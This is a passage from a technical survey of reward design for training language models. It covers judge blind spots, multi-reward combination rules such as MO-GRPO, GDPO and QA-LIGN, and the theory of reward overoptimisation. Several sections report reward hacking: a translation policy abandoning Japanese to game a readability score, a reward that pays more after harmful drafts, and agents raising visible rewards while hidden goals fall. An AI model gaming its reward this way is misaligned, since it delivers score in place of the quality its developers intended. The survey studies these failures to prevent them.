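Part of the damage comes from the judges' strictness. About 83 per cent of Llama's untrained answers on PopQA were right, so any grader that accepts only 35 per cent of the answers must reject at least 58 per cent of the right ones (1 − 0.35/0.83). When random rejections led to equally frequent refusals, the trained policies lost 50 per cent of the former-state capitals with Llama and 19 per cent with Qwen. The rest of the damage comes from the judges' pattern of mistakes.

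This separation is clearer when a judge accepts as many answers as the answer key does. Llama then lost 42 per cent of the capitals with the Qwen judge and 38 per cent with the Mistral judge, compared with 4 to 5 per cent with random rejections. It lost only 3 per cent with the Gemma judge and 7 per cent with the OLMo judge, so the loss depends heavily on the choice of judge.

The experiments used policies of 7 to 8 billion parameters and short factual questions, with some repeats on smaller models. Most settings had two to six runs. Yue and Vance also tried a task about refusals, but they could not test whether blind spots spread there because the judges' rejections did not concentrate on particular categories. It is also unknown whether blind spots spread in long answers or advice.

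The policy's own vote avoided most of the damage without labels or a judge. Its score was on average within 0.2 points of the answer key's. But it was 3.4 points worse for Qwen on TriviaQA, another question set, where the untrained policy often repeated the same wrong answers. Finding a safe threshold for the vote therefore requires a sample of labelled questions. A strong judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, still scored 2.0 points higher than the vote on average.

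### Policies that judge themselves

Motwani and colleagues used a frozen copy of the policy to judge its short stories, which have no correct answers to check against. When Qwen3-4B trained on the copy's overall score for a fixed rubric, the reward rose steadily, but the stories soon stopped improving. A measure of repeated phrases rose from 11.51 to 13.58 over training. Some stories also contained stray non-English tokens. In one, a meaningless string of symbols replaced the length of time a reporter had been covering small-town oddities.

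The researchers' alternative uses the win rate described above and adds a new criterion every 100 steps until all 13 are in use. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the older ones share the other half equally. The researchers chose 100 steps because when a policy was trained on a single criterion, the overall quality of its stories peaked at about that point and then declined, even though it kept improving on that criterion.

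This curriculum reduced the repetition score to 7.52, well below the untrained model's. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the curriculum-trained model's story to the untrained model's in 70.5 per cent of cases. GPT-5.2 judged the comparison with the fixed-rubric model and chose the curriculum-trained model's output in 71.4 per cent of cases.

Most of the improvement in stories came from the comparisons. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the full method beat the untrained model in 73.9 per cent of contests. Comparisons without the curriculum won 69.6 per cent, and the curriculum with ordinary scores won 55.7 per cent. On health questions, the curriculum with ordinary scores did nearly as well as the full method, gaining 13.4 per cent over the untrained model while the full method gained 14.6 per cent. Motwani and colleagues suggest that health criteria,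 such as listing every side effect, are easier to score one answer at a time.

Self-judging can also work with a fixed rubric. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses a frozen copy of the policy as the judge, but divides the reward among the answer's tokens. A calculation inside the judge estimates how strongly each token influenced the verdict, and more influential tokens get more of the reward. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this raised the score on academic questions to 68.9, compared with 65.9 when the whole answer shared one reward. A stronger model that was not used in training did the scoring, so the gain was not just a higher score from the policy's own judge. But the tokens that influence a judge may reflect style as much as content, and this method would reinforce both.

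## Combining several scores into one reward

A rubric turns several verdicts into one number by adding up their weights. Developers must do the same on a larger scale when they want a policy to be safe, readable and brief, because the update needs a single advantage for each answer. The rule they choose for combining the scores determines how far a gain in one can make up for a loss in another.

### Sums, minimums and thresholds

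The most common rule is a weighted sum:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

In a weighted sum, the weights determine how much a gain in one reward can make up for a loss in another. With weights of 0.95 for safety and 0.05 for reading level, raising the reading-level reward from 0 to 1 offsets a drop of 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053, in the safety reward. Under a minimum rule, r = min(r₁, r₂), a gain in the higher score can't offset a loss in the lower one, because only the lower score counts. A threshold rule ignores one component until another is high enough.

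The next table applies five rules to three invented answers. The safety reward comes from a toxicity classifier, and the reading-level reward from a readability formula. In the last row, the reading-level reward counts only if the safety reward is at least 0.9.

| | Rude but simple | Polite but difficult | Polite and fairly simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety reward | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Reading-level reward | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
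| Sum, equal weights | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Sum, weights 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Average, capped at the safety reward | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Safety, plus reading level above the threshold | 0.20 | 0.98 | 1.58 |

Equal weights and the plain minimum both rank the rude answer above the polite but difficult one. Under the minimum, the difficult answer's politeness doesn't count because its reading-level reward is 0. The other three rules avoid this ranking because they give safety a special role or a much larger weight.

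Taking the minimum also works badly when the rewards have different typical values. If the safety reward is above 0.99 for nearly every answer and the reading-level reward is usually around 0.5, the minimum is almost always the reading-level reward, and the policy learns almost nothing about safety from ordinary prompts.

### Weight and influence

A large weight does not guarantee that a component affects training. Suppose that a policy gives four harmless answers to one prompt, and the reward uses weights of 0.95 for safety and 0.05 for reading level:

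| Answer | Safety reward | Reading-level reward | Total | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9990 | 0.0 | 0.9491 | −1.28 |
| B | 0.9987 | 0.3 | 0.9638 | −0.47 |
| C | 0.9983 | 0.6 | 0.9784 | +0.33 |
| D | 0.9980 | 1.0 | 0.9981 | +1.42 |

The weighted safety rewards differ by at most 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00095, while the weighted reading-level rewards differ by up to 0.05. The combined ranking therefore follows reading level, even though safety has 19 times the weight. In this example, it is the reverse of the ranking by safety.

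One unsafe answer reverses this. If D's safety reward falls to 0.2, its total drops to 0.24 and its advantage to −1.73. The other three answers get advantages of +0.53, +0.58 and +0.62, so reading level still determines their order but makes little difference to their advantages.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derived the general result. If the components vary independently and the group is large, the correlation between a component and the GRPO advantage is

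standard deviation of the component / standard deviation of the total

If two uncorrelated components have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with their sum are 0.20 and 0.98. In a weighted sum, the standard deviations after weighting determine these correlations. In the group of four harmless answers, the weighted standard deviation of reading level is about 50 times that of safety.

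Each score's influence can therefore change during a run even though its weight stays fixed. As a policy stops writing unsafe answers, the safety rewards within each group become more alike, and reading level has the most influence on more of the prompts. A developer can check for this by recording how much each weighted component varies within groups of the policy's own answers.

### Unified Preference Optimization

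In their 2024 experiment, Badrinath and colleagues used these same weights, 0.95 and 0.05. Their method, Unified Preference Optimization (UPO), does not use GRPO and generates no answers during training. It learns from a fixed dataset by maximising

preference objective + γ × average of [exp(α(R − V) / β) × log π(answer given prompt)]

where π is the policy's probability, R is the combined automatic reward, and V is a small network's estimate of the reward to expect for that prompt. The second term is ordinary supervised training on the dataset's answers, except that answers with a higher reward than expected count for more. The exponential comes from the same solution of the KL-penalised objective that leads to DPO. The derivation also treats the dataset's answers as if the reference model had written them, which is only an approximation.

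For the preference objective, the main experiments used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). DPO needs pairs of answers, but KTO needs only a label for each answer, desirable or undesirable. With d as the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's, and z as the KL divergence between the two models, it maximises

σ(β(d − z)) for a desirable answer

σ(β(z − d)) for an undesirable answer

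The combined reward was

R = 0.05 × reading level + 0.95 × safety

The reading-level reward applied the grade mapping given earlier to textstat's consensus grade, and the safety reward was 1 minus toxic-bert's highest probability. Badrinath and colleagues describe the two rewards as a balance between a lexical objective and a content-level one. They based the weights on their view that preventing toxicity matters more, and did not tune them. Equal weights improved the overall score from GPT-4 but worsened safety.

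They trained five open models: Pythia with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and the first LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion. They avoided newer models whose developers had already trained them to be safe. The data came from Anthropic HH, OpenAssistant and SHP, three public collections of conversations and forum answers. Toxic-bert classified fewer than 5 per cent of the answers as unsafe.

#### Two baselines

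The paper mainly compares UPO with KTO. Both methods start from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so the starting model is a second baseline. The table gives averages over the five models.

| | SFT | KTO | UPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean grade | 7.60 | 9.09 | 7.46 |
| Reading-level reward | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Violations, most unsafe tenth of prompts | 36.2% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
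| Violations, most unsafe fifth of prompts | 35.6% | 43.9% | 29.6% |
| Violations, all prompts | 2.7% | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4 prefers the model to the dataset's chosen answer | 29.4% | 20.2% | 32.3% |

UPO's grade is 1.63 below KTO's but 0.14 below the starting model's, a difference that is well within the margin of error. About nine tenths of the reported improvement therefore undoes a rise that preference training had caused. Compared with the starting model, UPO lowered the grade in three of the five models and raised it in the other two.

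Preference training made answers harder to read, perhaps because the preferred answer was less readable than the rejected one in 54.1 per cent of the dataset's pairs. Pythia models trained with KTO also gave answers with a median length more than five times that of the dataset's preferred answers.

UPO's safety results are more convincing. On the most unsafe tenth of prompts, the violation rate was 17.5 percentage points lower with UPO than with KTO and 8.0 points lower than in the starting model. All five models improved on their starting point.

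The exponential in the loss may explain this difference between the two rewards. The loss code printed in the paper multiplies R − V by a single temperature, which Badrinath and colleagues set to 0.5. Moving an answer from the worst reading-level reward to the best therefore multiplies its weight by only exp(0.5 × 0.05) = 1.025. For safety, the factor is exp(0.5 × 0.95) = 1.61. Reading level thus had almost no influence on the loss, and most answers were about equally safe, so the second term was close to plain supervised training for most of the dataset. That alone could have pulled the grade back towards the starting model's. A run with the same reward for every answer would show how much of UPO's effect comes from the rewards.

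One run came closer to testing the reading-level reward by putting all the weight on it. In that run, LLaMA-13B reached a mean grade of 6.98, compared with 7.30 under the usual weights and 7.55 for its starting model.

Badrinath and colleagues also varied the weights on LLaMA-13B and correlated each weight with the reward it was supposed to raise. For UPO, the correlation was 0.75 for reading level and 0.48 for safety. For a version of PPO trained on the same fixed data, it was −0.24 for reading level, so a larger weight tended to go with slightly harder text. A third method, DRO-V, had correlations of zero for reading level and 0.11 for safety.

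Some other methods gained little from the two rewards. MODPO, which adds a reward margin to DPO's loss, had a violation rate of 46.8 per cent on the most unsafe tenth of prompts, compared with 50.2 per cent for DPO. Its mean grade was almost the same as DPO's. MODPO's update always raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. If the automatic rewards are much higher for the rejected answer, the update only shrinks towards zero, so the policy never learns to give the simpler or safer answer.

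#### Training and testing with one classifier

Badrinath and colleagues used an unusual definition of a violation, counting one whenever the model's answer had a probability more than 0.001 higher than the dataset's chosen answer in a harmful category. If the chosen answer has a toxicity probability of 0.001, a model answer at 0.003 counts as much as one at 0.9. When they repeated the test on LLaMA-7B with a tolerance of 0.1, UPO had 64 per cent fewer toxicity violations than DPO and 70 per cent fewer insult violations, so its advantage was not limited to trivial differences.

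But toxic-bert supplied both the reward and the violation scores. Badrinath and colleagues chose this on purpose, because it shows directly whether a method optimises the reward it is given. It does not show whether the answers were safer by any other standard, or whether the policy came to favour wording that toxic-bert wrongly scores as harmless. Exploiting such errors is less of a risk with UPO than with GRPO, because UPO only reweights existing answers and does not reward new wording generated by the policy.

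When asked how to take heroin in one of the paper's examples, the KTO model listed several ways, while the UPO model said that the drug was dangerous and illegal in some places. The second answer is safer, but neither uses abusive language, so toxic-bert's score probably had little to do with the improvement.

For each of 512 prompts, GPT-4 Turbo, which played no part in training, chose between the model's answer and the dataset's preferred answer, shown in random order. It chose UPO's answers 32.3 per cent of the time and the starting model's 29.4 per cent, which suggests that the extra rewards did not make the answers worse overall. This doesn't confirm that the answers became safer or more readable, because GPT-4 Turbo gave a single verdict covering safety, helpfulness and unnecessary length or complexity. PPO without either automatic reward scored 31.7 per cent, almost as much as UPO.

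### Readable Japanese in English

The UPO study could not test what happens when a policy searches for high-scoring text of its own. Ichihara and colleagues tested this by using GRPO to train small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The reward was the unweighted sum of two scores: BLEURT, a learned metric of how well a translation matches a reference, and jReadability, a readability formula for Japanese.

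When trained with plain GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct began to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese. Given a sentence about how technology has changed people's lives, it produced a simpler English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 on BLEURT. A model trained with the proposed alternative to GRPO translated the same sentence into Japanese and scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 on BLEURT.

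The English sentence has the higher total, 1.56 compared with 1.09, so the policy was optimising the sum correctly and the fault lay in the reward. The formula did not measure whether the text was in the right language, and BLEURT's penalty for the mistake was too small to change which sentence scored higher.

Their alternative, MO-GRPO, normalises each component within the group before adding them up:

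advantage = Σ (component − its group mean) / its group standard deviation

Suppose a group contains three Japanese translations with the scores above and one English sentence. GRPO gives the English sentence an advantage of +1.73 and the Japanese ones −0.58. MO-GRPO gives the English sentence +1.73 for readability and −1.73 for accuracy, a total of 0. The Japanese translations also get 0, so the policy has no incentive to switch languages. In real groups the Japanese translations differ from one another, so the policy can still learn which of them are better.

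If the K components vary independently, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage. For two components, this is 0.71, whatever their original scales.

The next table shows the results on a public translation test set. The last column gives GPT-4o-mini's comparison of each trained model's translations with the original model's.

| Model | Training | BLEURT | jReadability | Preferred to original |
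|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |
| Sarashina 2.2, 3B | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50.0% |
| Sarashina 2.2, 3B | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina 2.2, 3B | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
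| Qwen2.5, 3B | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |

GRPO raised readability and lowered accuracy in all three models, but the judge rated only Llama worse than its original. With MO-GRPO, the judge preferred the trained Qwen model in 88.8 per cent of comparisons although neither reward had changed by more than 0.01, so the rewards don't explain the judge's preference. No human assessed the translations.

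Larger groups made the problem worse under GRPO. As the number of translations per prompt increased from two to six, Sarashina's readability score rose from 0.77 to 0.87, while its BLEURT score fell from 0.67 to 0.64. With MO-GRPO, both scores stayed almost constant.

#### Repairing the reward instead

Translation into Chinese had the same weakness when TRank, a multilingual readability model, replaced jReadability. GRPO training raised the share of Llama's outputs that were not in Chinese from 14.7 to 68.7 per cent. The share was 70.7 per cent with Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and 5.6 per cent with MO-GRPO.

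Ichihara and colleagues then repaired the reward by giving a very bad readability score to any output that a language detector did not recognise as Chinese. With this change, only 1.2 per cent of GRPO's outputs were in the wrong language. The judge preferred GRPO's outputs to the original model's in 71.5 per cent of cases, compared with 74.0 per cent for MO-GRPO. A simple check for a known shortcut therefore worked nearly as well as a new algorithm. But the developer has to notice the shortcut before adding the check, whereas MO-GRPO mostly prevented it without a detector.

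Another experiment used two conflicting rewards, a reward model that tends to prefer long answers and a length score that was highest within 10 per cent of a reference answer's length. GRPO raised Qwen's reward-model score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO left the scores almost unchanged, at 5.51 and 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues regard staying close to the original model as the right outcome, but the scores would also have changed little if the two rewards had cancelled out and the model had learned little from training.

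#### The cost of equal influence

Normalising each component can exaggerate trivial differences in safety scores. In the example of the four harmless answers, MO-GRPO would give safety differences of up to 0.001 as much influence as the whole range of reading levels. If the developer then applied the weights of 0.95 and 0.05, the advantages would be +1.18, +0.48, −0.48 and −1.18, and the policy would learn almost entirely from differences that probably mean nothing. Ichihara and colleagues mention such weights as a possible extension, and warn that equal weighting can be wrong when one objective matters more, as with safety and style, or when one reward model is less reliable.

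A fixed scale avoids this. Ichihara and colleagues tried estimating each reward's mean and standard deviation on an older dataset and using those values throughout training. This also prevented reward hacking, so normalising within each group is not essential. If one answer in twenty has a safety reward of 0 and the rest have 1, the standard deviation is 0.22, and a difference of 0.001 within a group stays negligible at less than 0.005 of a standard deviation. However, the estimates can be wrong for new kinds of text. The translation datasets had different statistics in different domains, which Ichihara and colleagues say makes learning unstable.

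GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, 2026) also normalises each component within the group. It then adds the results with fixed weights and normalises the sum over the whole batch of prompts, according to *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The second normalisation keeps the overall size of the advantages the same however many components there are.

GDPO is meant to prevent different combinations of rewards from producing the same training signal. Suppose a group has two answers, each scored on a format test and a correctness test. If the first answer passes neither test and the second passes one, GRPO gives them −1 and +1. It gives the same values if the second answer passes both. GDPO normalises each reward separately before adding them, so with equal weights the sums are −1 and +1 in the first case and −2 and +2 in the second. It then normalises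 the sums across the whole batch, so the policy still gets a stronger signal from the group with the larger difference.

Qian and colleagues built on GDPO to train a judge on four rewards, and found that the format reward stopped improving after about 50 steps while the others were still rising. Their extension, AdaReward, increases the weight of rewards whose average is below their target and more slowly reduces the weight of those above it, within fixed limits. They report that this worked better than fixed weights. The lower limit matters for a safety reward, because without it a policy that has met its safety target could start to become less safe in exchange for gains on other rewards.

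### Testing components for consistency

Developers can also avoid conflicts by leaving some components out. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ALARM*, combined an overall reward from a general reward model with one more specific component, and used a threshold:

r = h if h is below the threshold

r = h + specific component if h is at or above the threshold

Here h is the overall reward. A sigmoid function makes the specific component positive, so an answer above the threshold always gets a higher reward than one below it. The thresholds were set so that about 30 per cent of the starting model's answers qualified.

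To choose the component, Lai and colleagues had the starting model answer each prompt twice, once by always taking the most probable token and once by random sampling. They then counted how often each candidate component ranked the two answers differently from the overall reward. For translation from Spanish into English, the candidates included a grammar checker, a score for how clearly the text was English, and a readability score from textstat. The grammar checker's ranking differed least often, so they chose it.

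Later results give only weak support for this choice. Lai and colleagues trained a separate policy with each candidate and compared the policies with one another:

| Component used | Average win rate, overall reward as judge | Average win rate, GPT-3.5-turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 51.6% | 50.6% |
| Readability | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Length | 49.7% | 50.1% |
| Language confidence | 49.2% | 48.7% |

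Grammar leads when the overall reward is the judge, but the test had used that same score to select grammar. With GPT-3.5-turbo as the judge, grammar and readability tie. Translating parliamentary speeches is also an unpromising test for a readability reward, because the source text largely determines how difficult the translation is to read.

A more basic limitation of the consistency test is that a component that always agrees with the overall reward adds no new information, while one that disagrees may measure something the overall reward does not. In a second task, answering questions from Wikipedia passages, a factuality score did better on the test than a relevance score. The policy trained with relevance had the lowest average win rate when judged by the overall reward (46.9 per cent), but the highest when judged by GPT-3.5-turbo (55.4 per cent, compared with 54.7 for factuality).

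The threshold rule had mixed results. In question answering, GPT-3.5-turbo preferred ALARM to training on the overall reward alone in 59.1 per cent of comparisons, and to a weighted sum in 54.0 per cent. It preferred ALARM and the factuality score alone about equally often. In translation, ALARM won 51.0 per cent of comparisons against the overall reward and 52.0 per cent against the weighted sum, but both margins were within the variation between training runs.

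### A cap on unsafe answers

Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025), in *QA-LIGN*, give safety a special role without a threshold. A language model scores each answer for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, each from −1 to 1, and the reward is

r = min(harmlessness, average of all three)

An answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness, 0.8 for honesty and −0.4 for harmlessness has an average of 0.43, but its reward is −0.4 because the reward is capped at the harmlessness score. Higher helpfulness or honesty scores cannot raise it. If the harmlessness score is above the average, the cap has no effect and the reward is the average.

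The three scores come from a rubric of 167 questions drafted by strong language models. The questions are grouped into 40 dimensions, such as tone or factual accuracy. Some questions are pass-or-fail, and an answer that fails one scores −1 for the whole dimension. Otherwise the dimension's score is its lowest grade, where an A is worth 1 and an F is worth −1. The harmlessness score is the average of its dimension scores.

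That average weakens the cap. Suppose harmlessness had ten relevant dimensions, and an answer failed a gate in one and got full marks in the other nine. Its harmlessness score would be 0.8. With scores of 0.9 for helpfulness and honesty, the reward would be 0.80, compared with 0.93 for an answer without the violation. The cap is strict only when harm shows up in many dimensions. If the harmlessness score were the minimum over its dimensions instead, one serious violation would be enough to lower the cap sharply, but so would one mistake by the judge.

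Dineen and colleagues trained an uncensored version of Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO for 100 steps on 1,600 harmful prompts. They used the same uncensored model as the judge because models trained for safety often refused to assess harmful text. By their formula, one update on 16 prompts with five answers each needs 167 judge calls per answer, or 167 × 5 × 16 = 13,360 calls in total.

| | DPO, 100 steps | DPO, 800 steps | QA-LIGN, 100 steps |
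|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, six general test sets | 34.9% | 18.4% | 18.7% |
| Successful attacks, HarmBench | 67.3% | 43.0% | 51.8% |
| Refusals of harmless prompts | 4.8% | 6.5% | 0.7% |

QA-LIGN matched the longer DPO run on the general test sets with an eighth of the steps, and it refused fewer harmless prompts than either DPO model. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the cap, because the two methods also differ in their training signal and in how the model answers. The QA-LIGN model writes a draft, reflects on it using the rubric and then writes a revision. Llama Guard 3, which judged the attacks, assessed only the revision.

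The reward for this two-step process works against the cap. With R₁ as the draft's capped reward and R₂ as the revision's, the total for a revision that improves on its draft is

R₁ + R₂ + 10 × (R₂ − R₁) = 11R₂ − 9R₁

so a worse draft earns more. A revision that scores 0.8 brings a total of 3.4 after a draft that scored 0.6, but 17.8 after a draft that scored −1. Dineen and colleagues found that harmful content persisted in the drafts after 100 steps, and they expect longer training to remove it. By this arithmetic, longer training would encourage harmful drafts for as long as the policy could still revise them well.

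## Do word-level measures displace the properties they stand for?

QA-LIGN's bonus for bad drafts comes from its designers' own formula, and changing the formula would remove it. A more general argument holds that rewards based on wording have a fault that no such repair removes. It has four premises:

1. A word-level measure depends on fewer features of a text than the property it stands for.
2. In human writing, those features and the property go together, because writers who aim for the property produce the features.
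3. Training favours any change that raises the score.
4. Changing the features is often easier than achieving the property.

A word-level score may overstate the improvement in the property it stands for. A stronger conclusion would be that the measure displaces the property, meaning that the property gets worse while the score rises. A developer can allow for an overstated gain, but if the property has been displaced, training has done harm.

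### Features that the score leaves out

The premise about missing features is plainly true of counts. Shuffling the words within each sentence of a leaflet makes it nonsense but leaves its Flesch-Kincaid grade unchanged. An incomplete measure might still be safe to optimise, and Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this is possible. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, A and B, for which

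proxy reward of A > proxy reward of B, but true reward of A < true reward of B

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms can score higher than another and be worth less to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less. Roughly, a reward can safely leave out features here if together they matter no more than any single feature it includes. A readability formula fails this condition by a wide margin, because it leaves out whether the text is true, complete and explained.

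The condition becomes much stricter when policies choose their answers at random, as language models do. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and a readability score ranks them in the same order as readers' understanding:

| Policy | Expected score | Expected understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives answer X | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Always gives answer Y | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Always gives answer Z | 0 | 0 |
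| Gives X 60% of the time and Z 40% | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The mixed policy scores higher than the one that always gives Y, but its readers understand less. A proxy must therefore match the gaps between the answers' true rewards as well as their order. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies can mix answers in any proportion, a non-constant proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does. Looking only at policies that score near the top on the proxy doesn't help.

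By this standard, almost every automatic reward is hackable, including the verdicts of a good language-model judge, so the theorem gives no special reason to distrust word counts. It also proves only that a harmful way of raising the score exists, and Skalse and colleagues stress that training may never find it.

They also describe a result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) that is closer to the argument about wording. If a proxy covers only some of the features that matter, optimising it can make the true reward arbitrarily low. This requires that each further gain in a feature brings less benefit and takes more away from the other features. Shortening sentences plausibly meets both conditions. Splitting a 40-word sentence helps readers and may lose nothing, while cutting a ten-word sentence to five words helps little and tends to remove qualifications.

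A word-level measure does not stand for another property when the form itself is the goal. If a newspaper needs a caption of at most 30 words, a word count fully measures that requirement. The caption must also describe the picture, which needs its own reward. If a developer uses the count to stand for concise writing, it can again displace the property it stands for, because a 30-word caption can still contain 20 unnecessary words.

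### Correlation before and after training

When a measured feature and the property it stands for go together in human writing, they may have a common cause. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of answers that are both longer and better because they are more informative. A policy rewarded for length can write longer answers that contain no more information.

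Even in text that no policy has optimised, such correlations can differ between kinds of text. Cardon and Doğruöz also correlated their measures with ratings of how well each simplified version preserved the original's meaning. Simplified sentences with more distinct words tended to receive higher ratings (a correlation of 0.231), while longer simplified paragraphs tended to receive lower ones (−0.433). Sentences that scored as harder on Linsear Write, a readability formula, were also rated as preserving slightly more meaning (0.231). A reward for lower grades would therefore work against preserving meaning, although grade accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in ratings.

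*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) includes correlation in its definition of reward hacking. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward on what a base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys when people drive normally. Simulated self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed blocked a motorway entrance, so that traffic already on the motorway moved faster while cars queuing behind the self-driving ones waited indefinitely.

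This definition covers only the strong conclusion. A policy that doubles its readability score without helping its readers is hacking in the usual, broader sense, but not under this definition.

The definition also leads to a guarantee. If r is the correlation under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

with both gains in standard deviations under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the trained policy has moved. To calculate it, divide the trained policy's probability for each answer by the base policy's, average this ratio over the trained policy's answers, and subtract 1.

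Suppose training raises the proxy by 0.8 standard deviations and χ² is 1. If the proxy's correlation with the true reward is 0.9, the true reward must rise by at least 0.40 standard deviations. If the correlation is 0.3, the lower bound is −0.51, which doesn't rule out a fall. The strongest correlation Cardon and Doğruöz found between any measure and rated simplicity was about 0.3.

The definition pools all prompts, so under GRPO, which compares only answers to the same prompt, the relevant correlation may be lower still.

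### True reward during optimisation

Gao and colleagues measured how the true reward changes as optimisation continues. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of annotators and treated its "gold" score as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller reward models. They then optimised GPT-3-style policies against the smaller models, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

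With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score closely followed

gold score = d × (α − β × d) for best-of-n

gold score = d × (α − β × log d) for reinforcement learning

where the starting policy scores 0, α sets the early gain and β the later loss. By the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. By the other formula, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and is back at its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Beyond that point, the policy is worse than before training. Gao and colleagues had chosen the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

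These results support both the argument and the objection that developers can use a stronger scorer. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score fell more slowly. More training data also helped, although there was almost no improvement below about 2,000 comparisons. A learned scorer can therefore postpone the decline by taking more features into account, whereas a readability formula has no training data or parameters to add to.

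Random error alone would support only the modest conclusion. If quality and scoring noise are independent and normally distributed, the expected gain in quality is the gain in score multiplied by

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the noise has a third as much variance as the quality, three quarters of the apparent gain is real, and quality never falls as the score rises, so the decline in the gold score must have another cause. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike any in the scorer's training data, for which signs such as length no longer indicate quality.

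*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. The study measured quality by GPT-4's preferences.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how far a policy can safely move for a given amount of preference data. In its theory, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. The allowance should therefore grow with log M, so ten times as much data justifies only 2.3 more units of divergence.

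They tested how the best gold score depends on M, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the score closely followed √log M. For the smallest scorer, √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation and log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the test hardly separates the two. For the larger scorers, √log M was more clearly the better fit.

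The rule is hard to apply to reinforcement learning. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers the starting model had already written, and Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves the model much further from its starting point than best-of-n does for a similar improvement. The theory also assumes a scorer that makes the best use of its data. A formula's built-in preference for short words is a different problem, which more comparisons would not fix.

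All these experiments used a model's score or preference in place of human judgement. The gold curves show how one learned scorer diverges from another, so they don't show any errors that both share.

### Shortcuts, penalties and small weights

Training can favour a shortcut that raises the score only if the policy already writes it occasionally. *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) argues that GRPO makes rewarded answers more probable but cannot create answers to which the starting model gives no probability. Many shortcuts meet this condition. Phrases like the "All rights reserved." that shortened RLAM's average sentence are common on web pages, so a language model will occasionally produce them without any reward.

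In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) found that a policy's existing habits can also prevent it from discovering better behaviour. They gave language models text versions of small grid games in which the visible reward differs from a hidden measure of what the designer wants. Reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters raised the visible reward without improving the hidden one, which sometimes fell. The models could already find a rewarding routine quickly, and they settled into it before trying a safer one. Prompts that encouraged exploration did not solve the problem. Because the tasks involved moving around a grid rather than writing advice, the study supports the premise about training but not the claim about wording.

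Contrary to the usual objection, a KL penalty limits such drift without ruling it out. In the solution that leads to DPO, a habit that adds g to the reward of any answer has its odds multiplied by exp(g/β), where β is the weight on the penalty. The next table applies this formula to a habit that gains 0.60, as the extra full stop did in the blood pressure instruction, for various weights on reading level and values of β.

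| Weight on reading level | β | Factor by which the odds rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | about 163,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | about 403 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.001 | about 10 trillion |

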